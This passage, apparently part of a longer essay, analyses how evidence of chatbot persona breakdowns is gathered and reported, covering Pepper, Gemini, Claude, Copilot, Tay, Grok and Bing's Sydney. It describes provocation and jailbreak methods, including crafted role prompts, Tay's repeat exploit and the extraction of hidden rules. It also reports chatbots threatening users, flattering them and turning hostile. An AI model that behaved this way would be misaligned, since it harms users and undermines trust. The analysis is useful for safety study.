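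The case of Chipotle, an American burrito chain, looks similar at first. In March 2026 a picture spread in which its ordering bot, Pepper, answered a request to "write a python script to reverse a linked list", a standard programming exercise. Different publications then gave incompatible accounts:

| Date in 2026 | Account | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | Pepper "can apparently" write code | A *Bon Appétit* newsletter describing the post |
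| 24 March | The post is genuine and Chipotle has fixed the fault | CX Foundation, citing the LinkedIn post |
| 9 April | The picture is a fake and Pepper can't code | Chipotle's spokeswoman |
| 4 June | Pepper did write code, and developers built a tool on it | Gizmodo, after interviewing one of them |

Nothing in the newsletter, which Recently Heard reposted, suggests that its writers tried the bot. CX Foundation traces the picture to Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, and also lists Docket among products for testing customer service bots. Hooda therefore has a commercial reason to publicise a bot's failure, though that doesn't mean the picture is fake.

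In CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Chipotle spokeswoman Sally Evans wrote that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper didn't use generative AI. She did not reply when the reporter asked what Pepper did use and why Chipotle believed the image was fake. The apparent original poster did not reply either. CIO fairly called the example unconfirmed. Fast Company later quoted the denial but left out the unanswered questions, and presented the post as an earlier instance of the same kind of hoax.

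Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* contradicts Chipotle. It reports that the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server, and that another developer, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect Pepper to a programming tool he named ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle then changed its product to block such use. The article doesn't describe a test by the reporter, and it is unclear when the tool stopped working. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes a statement on the project's page that Pepper was "still live" a day after Gizmodo called the project short-lived.

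Still, published software that strangers can run is harder to fake than a picture. If Gizmodo is right, Pepper could write code, and Chipotle was wrong to deny it. Chipotle could still be right that the picture was fake, since somebody may have forged a picture of something the bot really did. The case belongs in the record as disputed.

Similar claims about Amazon's shopping assistant turned out to be true. CIO's reporters repeated the examples and got the assistant to write a short program and give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. This is a mild, borderline case of persona breakdown, because the assistant went off task without changing its manner. But one real case makes the next fake more believable, and readers can't tell a real screenshot from a fake by looking at it.

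### Google's answer to the faked AI Overviews

Google had a comparable problem in May 2024, soon after it introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. These summaries have no persona to break, but they led to the best-known dispute about faked AI screenshots. People shared summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. In its 30 May statement, *AI Overviews*, Google accepted that some strange results were real but said that "a very large number" of the screenshots were fakes. It said that the summaries shown in images about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression had never appeared.

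Google can check its own logs, so its denial deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But it had a stake in the answer, and it didn't publish how many screenshots were fake or how it identified them. The Decoder overstated the claim in *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"*, reporting that Google said most of the shared screenshots were fake, which the statement doesn't say. Quartz weakened the claim by listing a summary that told a depressed user to jump off a bridge as one of the viral cases, then quoting Google's statement that some screenshots were fakes.

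Google advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. That works on the day the image appears, but by the time of the statement Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. If a search didn't reproduce the result in the screenshot, the image could be fake or Google could have fixed the fault.

The real errors came from unusual searches. Google pointed out that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article. A screenshot of that answer can be authentic and still be very weak evidence of how well Google answers common searches, such as those for train times.

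Google also said it had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This rate covers only violations, such as potentially harmful or obscene content. A summary could be wrong or ridiculous without being counted, so the figure doesn't supply the base rate that is usually missing. It isn't a rate per search either, because "unique queries" presumably means that a search typed by a million people counts once.

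The word "found" is also ambiguous, because Google didn't say in its statement how it found the violations. It introduced the figure while describing how it monitored feedback and external reports. If it found the violations that way, the figure is reported cases divided by exposure, which is p × r in the notation used earlier, and the true rate could be much higher. If it checked a random sample instead, the figure is an estimate of p itself.

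### Gemini's "please die"

The case with the strongest evidence involves Google's Gemini. In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using the chatbot for homework about the problems of ageing adults. It told him that he was a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended with "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* printed the whole message and reported that Reddy's sister was beside him when it appeared. He told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day.

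According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*, the user posted screenshots on Reddit with a link to the conversation on Google's own site. The link set the case apart because anyone could read the exchange instead of relying on a witness and a printed message, which are only testimony. PC Gamer found that Gemini answered in its standard way until around 20 questions in. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 845*, the Japanese version of its entry on the case, preserves the link in an editor's note.

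The link to the shared conversation makes forgery very unlikely, because Google hosted the page. Readers can also check it for an earlier message that set up a hostile character, and the reports describe only homework questions. But a shared conversation might not display saved instructions or memory, and it can't show how many similar conversations went normally.

Journalists' retellings were less reliable than the log. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* includes the useful detail that Gemini's outburst came after the student asked it to verify a fact, but it wrongly refers to Reddy as a woman.

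Google's response settled most of the remaining doubt. According to Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die*, Google told several outlets that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that it was taking action to prevent similar outputs. It did not call the reply a fake, although it had been quick to do so with AI Overviews six months earlier. Admitting to an embarrassing reply was against Google's interest, so the admission is good evidence that the reply was genuine. The statement is a poor explanation, though, because the message was perfectly coherent and Google did not say what caused it or how often such replies occur.

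PPC Land describes more screenshots, which Kol Tregaskes posted on X two days after the original exchange. In these, the user answers "But I don't want to", and Gemini drafts further messages urging him to die. The screenshots suggest that the hostility wasn't confined to a single message, but they don't show how often it begins, because one death wish in a conversation makes another more likely. PPC Land also gives the later date for the whole episode, so somebody compiling cases from news reports might count it twice.

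### When other users get the same reply

No such link seems to have accompanied Claude's "darkest secret" reply of March 2026, about training that kills off less compliant versions. According to NDTV, variations of the prompt reportedly produced similar answers, which it takes as a sign of a pattern rather than a unique event.

If several people who don't know each other get gloomy answers about training from the same question, it matters less whether the first screenshot was genuine. One user's unusual settings then can't explain the answers, and something about Claude makes them reasonably likely when a user asks for a dark secret.

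The retry problem also applies across users, because people who copy a viral prompt and get a bland answer seldom post it. The posted screenshots therefore don't show how likely a dark answer is. Suppose 10,000 people tried the prompt and 50 posted a dark answer. Those 50 screenshots would look like overwhelming confirmation, but the rate could be one in 200 if everyone who got a dark answer posted it, or 90% if few did. A chatbot with web search might also find coverage of the original reply and echo it.

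A small planned test would be more informative than the 50 pictures. A tester could give the same model version the exact prompt 20 times, each time in a new conversation with memory and custom instructions off, and publish all 20 answers. If 14 of them were dark, that would show the reply was typical for that prompt. If none were, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the rate of dark answers to that prompt was below about 14%.

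A few users' failure to reproduce a reply shown in a screenshot is weak evidence that the screenshot is fake. A reply that occurs on average once in 200 tries has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 20 tries. It takes nearly 600 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Nor would a successful test give a rate for ordinary use, in which hardly anyone asks for a dark secret.

### Which posts spread

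After someone posts a screenshot, other people decide whether it spreads. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman, 2012) examined which of nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles published over three months reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles were more likely to make the list if they evoked emotions that excite people. An article that was one standard deviation angrier than average was about 34% more likely to make it, and the figure for awe was about 30%. Sadness, which tends to make people passive, lowered the chance by about 16%. The analysis accounted for where articles had appeared on the website. Because articles differ in many other ways, Berger and Milkman also ran experiments, and found that people were more willing to share a story when they read a version written to be more amusing or more infuriating.

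*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Claire Robertson and colleagues, 2023) has better evidence of cause and effect, because the website Upworthy had routinely shown randomly chosen groups of readers different headlines for the same story. Across more than 22,000 of these trials and some 370 million views, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, enough to take an average headline from about 15.4 clicks per thousand views to 15.8.

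Neither study looked at chatbot posts. One measured how often people emailed newspaper articles, which takes more thought than reposting a picture, and the other measured clicks rather than shares. The general direction of their findings probably still applies, which suggests that an insult will spread further than a vague, sulky answer. News coverage of Gemini's reply fits this pattern, with CBS News, PC Gamer and Windows Central all putting "please die" in the headline. But the McDonald's posts spread without any menace. They offered a joke and a way to save money, and Berger and Milkman found that practical value also helped an article reach the most-emailed list.

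Small effects like these can compound as a post is shared, which may help explain why some breakdowns become famous and others vanish. In an invented example, 100 people see a dull post and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 others. The tenth round of sharing reaches about 35 people, and the audience is still shrinking. If the sharing rate is 34% higher, at about 1.2, the tenth round reaches about 650 people and the audience is still growing. Berger and Milkman did not measure chains of reposts, but the example shows how a moderate difference in appeal can decide whether the public ever hears of a case.

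Fakes are also probably more common among the most widely shared screenshots than among all screenshots, because a forger can write whatever will spread and isn't limited to what the chatbot said.

### From a cropped image to a replicated log

The table below ranks types of evidence by how many rival explanations they rule out, from weakest to strongest. A company's response can move a case up or down the ranking. An admission, such as Google's over Gemini, is strong evidence that a reply was genuine. A denial is much weaker evidence that a reply was faked, unless the company explains how it knows, which Chipotle did not do.

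| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped image with no traceable source | Somebody made or captured the image | Whether the chatbot wrote the words | McDonald's assistant |
| Image from a named person | The same, with someone to question | Forgery, earlier turns, settings, retries | Chipotle's Pepper |
| Similar replies reported by several users | The prompt probably can produce such replies | How many people tried and got nothing odd | Claude's "darkest secret" |
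| A reporter repeats the behaviour | The product did this when tested | How often it happens, and whether the first image was genuine | Amazon's assistant |
| Conversation on the developer's own site | The chatbot wrote the words after the visible turns | Saved settings, memory, frequency | Gemini's "please die" |
| Full log with settings, model version and all attempts | The reply occurred under known conditions | Whether other accounts get it | None of these cases |
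| The same log, repeated by others who count every attempt | A rate for that prompt and model version | The rate in ordinary use | None of these cases |

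## Users who provoke the chatbot

A complete and authentic log can still come from a user who set out to cause a breakdown. A breakdown is provoked if it follows a user's attempt, deliberate or not, to steer the chatbot out of its persona. When a case becomes famous, the developer often replies that users provoked it, and is often right. How much this excuses the developer depends on what the users did.

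### From an ordinary question to an organised attack

Users provoke chatbots to very different degrees:

| Degree | What users do | Case |
|---|---|---|
| No provocation | Ask an ordinary question | Grok brings up "white genocide" when asked about baseball, May 2025 |
| Leading question | Signal the answer they expect | Senator Bernie Sanders interviews Claude, March 2026 |
| Invited role-play | Offer the chatbot another character | Copilot becomes "SupremacyAGI", February 2024 |
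| Stress test for entertainment | Push the chatbot to see what happens | "Emma" repeats a letter, late 2026 |
| Coordinated campaign | Organise to get offensive output | Tay, March 2016 |

The rows are ordered roughly from the least to the most determined users. For example, asking a chatbot to repeat a letter takes less cunning than inventing a second identity for it. The order doesn't show how easily each chatbot gave way.

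A user on X asked Grok whether a claim about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok's reply discussed violence against white farmers in South Africa and never mentioned baseball. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that questions about animals and taxes got similar replies. The users had not provoked these replies. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

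In a video with over two million views, Sanders asked Claude about AI and privacy, and then whether there should be a moratorium on AI data centres. Claude said a moratorium had some advantages but that it preferred strict rules on data collection. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such rules, and asked again. Claude replied that he was "absolutely right", that it had been "naive about the political reality", and that a moratorium was a pragmatic response.

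Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders "Interviewed" A Chatbot To Expose AI's Secrets* treats this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That is plausible, but Sanders had also given Claude an argument, and revising an answer in response to an argument isn't a fault. The exchange would be better evidence of sycophancy if Claude had also reversed itself for someone who pushed without giving a reason. It is a borderline persona breakdown at most, since Claude's manner never changed. Outsiders also don't know whether Sanders's team prepared Claude before filming.

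Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, then interviewed Claude himself. He told it beforehand that he wanted to show how silly Sanders's interview was, and he got answers critical of Sanders. He considers both interviews worthless as evidence about policy, but in his own he accidentally tested whether Claude would correct a false premise. He asked Claude about the moment when Sanders told it that it was "being naive". In the exchange as Techdirt quotes it, Claude used that word about itself, and Sanders never said it. Claude didn't correct the mistake, and went on to condemn its earlier reversal as the result of social pressure.

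The Copilot prompt also relied on false information. In it, the user politely objected to an invented name, SupremacyAGI, and an invented duty to worship the chatbot, as if both were established facts. The prompt didn't ask Copilot to play a role, but the invented facts described a tyrannical machine, and Copilot answered as one. "I am your superior and your master", it wrote in a reply that Understanding AI describes as typical. Not every attempt seems to have worked, since IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* quotes a reply in which Copilot cheerfully offered to continue "as equals and friends". Microsoft called the behaviour "an exploit, not a feature", according to the Daily Dot, and fixed it within days.

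Emma is a talking chatbot from the company Nuance Labs, with the face and voice of a real actor. The Free Press Journal describes a viral video in which a woman tells it to say "A" 100 times without stopping. Emma complied only after the woman insisted. Its speech then broke down into unintelligible words and ended in what sounded like a demonic laugh. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the model generates sound, in which case the demonic quality was the listeners' interpretation. People who test a chatbot for an audience can also make normal behaviour look sinister. When Emma guessed that the streamer Kai Cenat's favourite artist was Michael Jackson, a reasonable guess about almost anyone, he jokingly called it a "demon".

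### How much of Tay's output came from its users

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Tay began with harmless banter. A few hours later, a user of 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, linked to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The trolls exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. Within 16 hours Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and Microsoft took it offline.

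Trolls dictated some of Tay's tweets. A 2016 press report in the AI Incident Database attributes many of the worst ones to a function that repeated users' words. Those tweets are poor evidence about Tay's persona because the trolls supplied the words. They are better evidence of a design mistake, since Microsoft let strangers dictate public messages under Tay's name.

Tay also posted offensive tweets that users had not dictated. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, Tay called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a "stunning, beautiful woman" in one tweet and denied that she was a woman in another. Nobody had asked it to repeat either statement. In an example from IEEE Spectrum, a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from "Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum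 attributes this to Tay having absorbed the trolls' language and reused it unprompted.

In *TayAndYou*, Smerity argues instead that Tay was toxic before any trolls interacted with it, because Microsoft had trained it on toxic text. Smerity found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a response written a month earlier, and suggests that most of the replies that drew attention were near copies of older text. On this view, Tay may have learned nothing from its users during its day online.

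The Gervais reply fits either explanation, and so do the harmless first hours, because a toxic model can seem pleasant until a user brings up a subject like Hitler. The older copies of Tay's replies are direct evidence for Smerity's view, but only for those replies, and the ones that attracted attention may not be typical of the other 90,000 or so. Only Microsoft had the logs and training data that could settle the question.

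Microsoft publicly blamed users. According to Northern Public Radio, the company first said that some people had decided to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". A day later the head of Microsoft Research apologised, but accepted responsibility only for failing to anticipate the abuse. Critics thought this was far too little. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) quotes one of them, Sinders, who wrote that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw".

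If Smerity is right that the trolls only brought out what Microsoft had trained into the chatbot, then Microsoft was responsible for more than a lack of foresight. According to IEEE Spectrum, the trolls supplied the material, but Microsoft had built a system that learned from whoever talked to it.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok's public account answers people who tag it in posts on X. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, a software update added outdated instructions, which xAI later described as unintended.

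On 8 July an account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods and called them "future fascists". According to *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* (Tufekci, 2025), the account was fake and designed to stir outrage. Grok responded with the claim that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-white activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. A user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to dealing with this problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

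Grok was inconsistent at first. The YouTuber Aric Floyd, quoted in Understanding AI, said that it praised Hitler when baited and then called him a "genocidal monster" when asked to follow up. The praise got more attention. One user asked whether Grok would rather be called MechaHitler, after a video game villain, or a name mocking Jews. It chose MechaHitler, and the post spread. Grok, which had access to users' reactions through its live feed, began using the name in other conversations.

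Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting. xAI disabled the account's replies about 16 hours after the update, citing an increase in abusive use.

The company's explanation changed over the following days. On 9 July its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. In a statement late that Friday, xAI blamed the update. Its staff had run experiments on the added instructions and identified three that caused the behaviour. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok set aside its core values to engage users, and reinforce any hate speech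 already present in a thread.

Musk's explanation and the company's are compatible, since the developer's instructions made Grok easy to provoke and users then provoked it. X had plenty of trolls before 7 July, so provocation alone doesn't explain why Grok broke down on the 8th. The instructions never mentioned Hitler, so they can't fully explain why Grok settled on him. But they told Grok to match the user's tone, which let hostile users shape its persona, and those users quickly did.

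xAI's account of its own mistake may still be incomplete. Tufekci blames the earlier line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added on purpose. The timing favours the later update, because the worst replies came within hours of it, but both changes were active on 8 July and both encouraged Grok to offend. Tufekci also describes an exchange with Grok 4, which xAI released soon after the episode. A user asked which group was primarily responsible for mass migration to the West and demanded a one-word answer, and Grok replied "Jews". If xAI had removed the outdated instructions by then, they can't have been the only problem. The question was itself a leading one, though, as the one-word limit left hardly any room to reject its premise.

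### The argument from provocation

Microsoft relied on the users' intentions in February 2024, when it responded to a wider set of disturbing Copilot replies. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, quote its statement. The behaviour was limited to a few prompts that were "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and people who used the service as intended would not experience it. Defenders of other chatbots make similar arguments, which usually amount to this:

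1. The users who got the famous replies were trying to get them.
2. Such attempts are rare in real use.
3. A persona that gives way only when users push it is under the developer's control the rest of the time.
4. The famous replies therefore say nothing about how reliably the developer controls the persona in ordinary use.

The people who attacked Tay set out to provoke it, but some Copilot users denied doing the same. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first encouraged him to live, then suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for. Fraser said he had done nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" to get this reply. Another user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they caused extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, used more, and said it didn't care whether the user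 lived or died.

Fraser's remark is better evidence than the OECD's AI-generated summary of the same episode, because he was describing his own conversation. But he denied only that he had used a trick, so he may still have been testing Copilot, and the emoji request may also have been a test. This hardly matters for the question of control, because someone in real distress could have sent the same words. Copilot would have had only the text to respond to, so that person could have received the same reply.

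*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok on X between March and early October 2025. The most common topics included national politics, wars and vaccines, and people often asked Grok to settle an argument. The researchers found that Grok generally withstood direct abuse, but that users got past its safeguards without any technical skill, for example by giving it a persona or setting a tone for it to match.

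The finding doesn't measure how common provocation is across all chatbot conversations. It is probably less common in private chats, because X is unusually combative and its users perform for an audience. The dataset also covers 8 July, when Grok had instructions to match the user's tone, but those were active for only 16 hours out of seven months and are unlikely to account for much of the pattern.

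Even if only a small share of conversations involve provocation, the number can be large. By a conservative estimate, ChatGPT has three billion conversations a month, so if one in 1,000 involved provocation, that would be more than three million. Assuming that provocation is rare also overlooks users who provoke a chatbot unintentionally. People lose their temper with chatbots, ask leading questions and write stories about villains, mostly without trying to make the chatbot misbehave. These are ordinary conversations, but a breakdown in one could still count as provoked. A persona can also drift over a long conversation without any provocation.

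Developers have their strongest argument on the third premise. A chatbot is supposed to respond to its users. A novelist who asks for a frightening villain should get one, and trolls exploit much the same ability that lets the chatbot write a villain's lines. Some yielding to users is therefore intended, and a developer who removed it completely would make the chatbot worse for nearly everyone.

Developers can also point out that a short, polite prompt may have been hard to find, since the public doesn't see the failed attempts. The SupremacyAGI prompt took a few seconds to copy, but hardly anyone would type it by accident. A weakness that only such a message can trigger does ordinary users little harm, even if the result is alarming.

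Microsoft based Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot that by 2016 had 20 million registered users, mainly in China, and more than 10 billion conversations. Neff and Nagy write that functionally similar code became a "racist sociopath" among American users but by all accounts worked well in China. The comparison is something like a natural experiment, and it suggests that the users made the difference.

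The comparison between Tay and XiaoIce is weaker than it looks. Neff and Nagy note that the Chinese networks XiaoIce used are less public than Twitter. An English-speaking researcher would have been far less likely to hear of an offensive reply in a private Chinese conversation than of one of Tay's tweets. XiaoIce may have behaved much better than Tay, but part of the apparent difference may be that its failures were harder for outsiders to see. Microsoft also chose to release Tay on a platform already notorious for harassment, so it could have prepared for hostile users.

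The more general reply to developers is that the amount of pressure needed to break a persona is a measure of reliability. If one chatbot's persona breaks in response to one in 100 leading questions and another's to one in 10,000, the second chatbot's developer controls its persona better, whatever the users intended. Ordinary conversations also contain some pressure, even when nobody wants a breakdown. Suppose one in 20 includes a leading question or a heated argument, and the persona breaks in one in 100 of those. That alone produces a breakdown in one of every 2,000 ordinary conversations.

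Both sides are right about different prompts. Responses to light pressure are evidence about ordinary use to the extent that the prompts resemble what ordinary people write. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to say "A" 100 times or tells it that the law requires them to worship it. Many people do push back when they dislike an answer, as Sanders did, and some write to a chatbot in distress. Claude's polite reversal may therefore be better evidence of everyday reliability than Copilot's threats of torture, though it is much less shocking and it is doubtful whether it counts as a breakdown.

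Tufekci concludes that developers can only nudge language models, not control them, but the cases support a weaker claim. Developers' choices clearly have large effects. Copilot now insists on its own name when someone tries the old prompt, and a few lines of instructions were apparently enough to transform Grok. However, xAI did not foresee what those lines would do once hostile users replied to Grok.

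### Why provoked cases crowd the record

Someone who sets out to provoke a chatbot is watching for a strange reply, knows that it came from the chatbot, and often intends to publish it. The case therefore passes the filters of detection, attribution, recording and disclosure almost automatically. A user who only wanted a cake recipe could miss the strange reply, blame it on something else, or never save or report it. Provoked cases would therefore dominate the public record even if most breakdowns happened to users who weren't trying to cause one.

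Suppose an invented chatbot has held a billion conversations, of which a million were deliberate provocations. One provocation in ten succeeds, and one success in 100 becomes known, which gives 1,000 known cases. The other 999 million conversations were ordinary use, and exactly one breakdown from them is known. Two very different chatbots could produce this record:

| | Base rate in ordinary use | Breakdowns in ordinary use | Share that becomes known | Known cases |
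|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable chatbot | 1 in a million | About 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Undependable chatbot | 1 in 10,000 | About 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

For both chatbots, 1,000 of the 1,001 known breakdowns were deliberately provoked. Of all breakdowns, known or not, about 99% were provoked for the dependable chatbot, but half of the undependable one's happened to people who weren't trying to provoke anything. Developers who cite the 1,000 provoked cases as a sign that ordinary users are safe are therefore mistaken, as are critics who cite them as a sign that ordinary users are at risk.

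A very low reporting probability for ordinary use is plausible, because only the user sees a reply in a private chat, and even public replies mostly go unnoticed. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 prompts and replies on X, found that the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. In a different sample, Migliarini and colleagues calculated an average of about 39 likes per reply. An average so far above the median suggests that a few replies get most of the attention.

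The unprovoked cases in the record are more useful. Grok's remarks about South Africa and Gemini's "please die" both followed ordinary questions, so the base rate of breakdowns in ordinary use is above zero for those products. Grok's fault in May 2025 was also easy to discover, because one change to its instructions affected public replies to many unrelated questions at once. People are much less likely to notice a pattern when a fault affects one private conversation in 10,000.

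## Journalists, and the case of Bing's chatbot in 2023

Three of the seven best-known breakdowns became widely known through journalists, and both main incident databases depend heavily on news articles. Journalists' judgments about what is worth a story therefore greatly influence which breakdowns the public hears about.

### What makes a breakdown news

Researchers call the qualities that journalists look for in a story news values. The University of Massachusetts Amherst's *News Values* lists surprise, conflict, drama, bad news and the involvement of powerful organisations, among others. It also lists exclusivity, which means one outlet has the story first or alone.

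The story of a chatbot telling a columnist to leave his wife has nearly all of these. A search tool declaring love is surprising, the marriage supplies the conflict, Microsoft is one of the world's largest companies, and only the columnist had the transcript, which also gave him ready-made quotations. A chatbot message like "please die" fits in a headline, while a reporter covering a biased credit-scoring model has to explain some statistics first.

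Slow breakdowns have few of these qualities. van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues (2019), in *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, explain that journalists favour negative events partly because they are unambiguous and happen quickly. When a chatbot becomes slightly more flattering every day for three weeks, the change is slow and ambiguous.

Fashions in reporting also affect the public record. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, examined the press reports that the AI Incident Database had collected on events since 1996. They used a language model to represent each report's wording as numbers, grouped the reports by topic, and mapped them so that similar reports lay close together. The few reports from 2015 and 2016 dealt mainly with robots, self-driving cars, and racism and sexism in search algorithms. After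 2018, coverage of robots declined and reporters turned to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI increased sharply in 2023.

The three were students doing coursework, and nobody had peer-reviewed their results. They didn't compare the coverage with the number of robot accidents, so they couldn't tell whether robots had caused less trouble or reporters had lost interest. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attribute to a limitation in data collection and not to a real decline in incidents. The totals alone therefore give a misleading picture of a quiet year followed by a sharp rise. Bing's chatbot appeared early in that rise, less than three months after ChatGPT, when almost any strange reply from a chatbot was new.

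### More coverage of fewer air crashes

Nobody has an independent count of persona breakdowns to compare with the coverage. Such a count exists for air crashes, because official investigators record them whether or not newspapers cover them.

Van der Meer and colleagues searched four national Dutch newspapers for articles from 1991 to 2015 that mentioned an airliner crash. They found 9,443 among almost 3.5 million articles, or about one in 370. They calculated the share of each year's articles that mentioned a crash, so that a newspaper's growth wouldn't look like growing interest in crashes. Over the 25 years, that share rose while commercial crashes and the resulting deaths fell.

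In the Dutch study, a growing share of articles covered a shrinking number of crashes, which implies that coverage per crash rose on average, though the study didn't calculate this. *Do news media kill?* (2022), a follow-up study of American media from 1996 to 2017, also found that accidents became more prominent in the news in a way that didn't match the real trends. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, explicitly describes the American finding as a rise in news attention per fatal accident.

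One disaster may account for much of the Dutch increase. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 196 Dutch citizens. The researchers' search covered planes that had been "downed", and the largest group of articles from 2011 to 2015 featured words like "rebels" and "tribunal", as one would expect if Flight 17 dominated the later coverage. Flight 17 is less likely to explain the American result, because the disaster mattered much less to American newspapers.

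The mismatch also appears outside aviation. Penn Engineering's *How the Media Distorts Perceptions on Chronic Disease Risks* describes research by Calvin Isch, who searched 823,406 American news articles for 14 causes of death. He found that sensational risks received too much coverage relative to their death rates and chronic risks too little.

Articles about chatbot breakdowns could multiply even as breakdowns per conversation become rarer, as happened with plane crashes. Coverage could also fade as strange replies become familiar. Crash coverage kept growing after flying had been routine for decades, but crashes kill people, and a chatbot insulting someone is no longer very newsworthy once several others have done it.

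### Bing's first week

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a new version of its Bing search engine, which included a chatbot developed with OpenAI. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces the chatbot's hidden instructions. They gave it the internal name Sydney and told it to keep that name secret. Its replies were supposed to be positive, entertaining and engaging, and to avoid controversy.

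The first testers were a poor sample of people who use search engines. They had joined a waiting list for a chatbot that was widely discussed in the technology industry, and many presumably wanted to see what it would do. Several of these testers were reporters.

*AI #1*, a roundup of that week's events, collects the screenshots that circulated first. Marvin von Hagen had published the chatbot's hidden rules on Twitter. When the chatbot found out, it called him a potential threat to its integrity and told him that its rules were more important than not harming him. Another user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and complained that he had "not been a good user". It told a third user, Adam, that he was its favourite, then produced summaries of conversations they had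 supposedly had at Halloween and Christmas, months before he could have talked to it.

Users had provoked some of the other replies. In one exchange the chatbot called the user a liar, and *AI #1* notes that the user was lying about being somebody else and having superpowers. But the person who wanted to see *Avatar* had asked an ordinary question and then corrected a mistake.

### Kevin Roose's questions

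*New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours. The paper published the conversation on 16 February, so anyone can check what he asked before each reply.

Roose began by asking about the chatbot's identity, its rules, and its code name, which other people had already reported. It refused to show him the rules, but said it felt good about them and didn't wish to change any. When he asked what new ability it would like, it chose seeing images. He also asked whether it was anxious and what caused it stress. These are odd things to ask a search tool, but its replies were still cheerful and mostly in character.

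In McGregor's reproduction, Roose's fifteenth message brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the traits a person hides from the world. Roose asked what the chatbot's shadow self was like. It answered that it was just a chat mode and probably had nothing to hide, but then said that perhaps it did have one. Roose suggested what such a self might wish for, including different rules, and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot agreed, but asked him to remember that this was "not the real me". It then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Roose praised its honesty and asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer.

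According to *AI #1*, Roose then asked which destructive acts might satisfy the shadow self. The chatbot began to list some, but a refusal replaced the list. He got another list by asking hypothetically. When he kept pressing, the chatbot called him pushy and manipulative and asked to end the conversation. Roose switched to friendlier questions, assured it he was its friend, and asked for a secret it had never told anyone. It said it was in love with him. When he said he was married, it replied that he wasn't happy in his marriage, and it kept insisting until he ended the conversation.

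McGregor compares the chatbot to an improv actor, who accepts whatever premise a partner introduces and builds on it. He argues that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the statistics of human writing on the internet can explain every reply in the transcript. This works well for the shadow self, because Roose introduced the idea and encouraged the chatbot to play along. But an explanation that draws on everything people write online could be made to fit almost any reply afterwards. It also fits the ending less closely, because Roose asked for a secret, not a declaration of love, and the chatbot carried on after he gave it a good reason to drop the subject. His questions are a much better explanation for the chatbot leaving its persona than for its failure to return.

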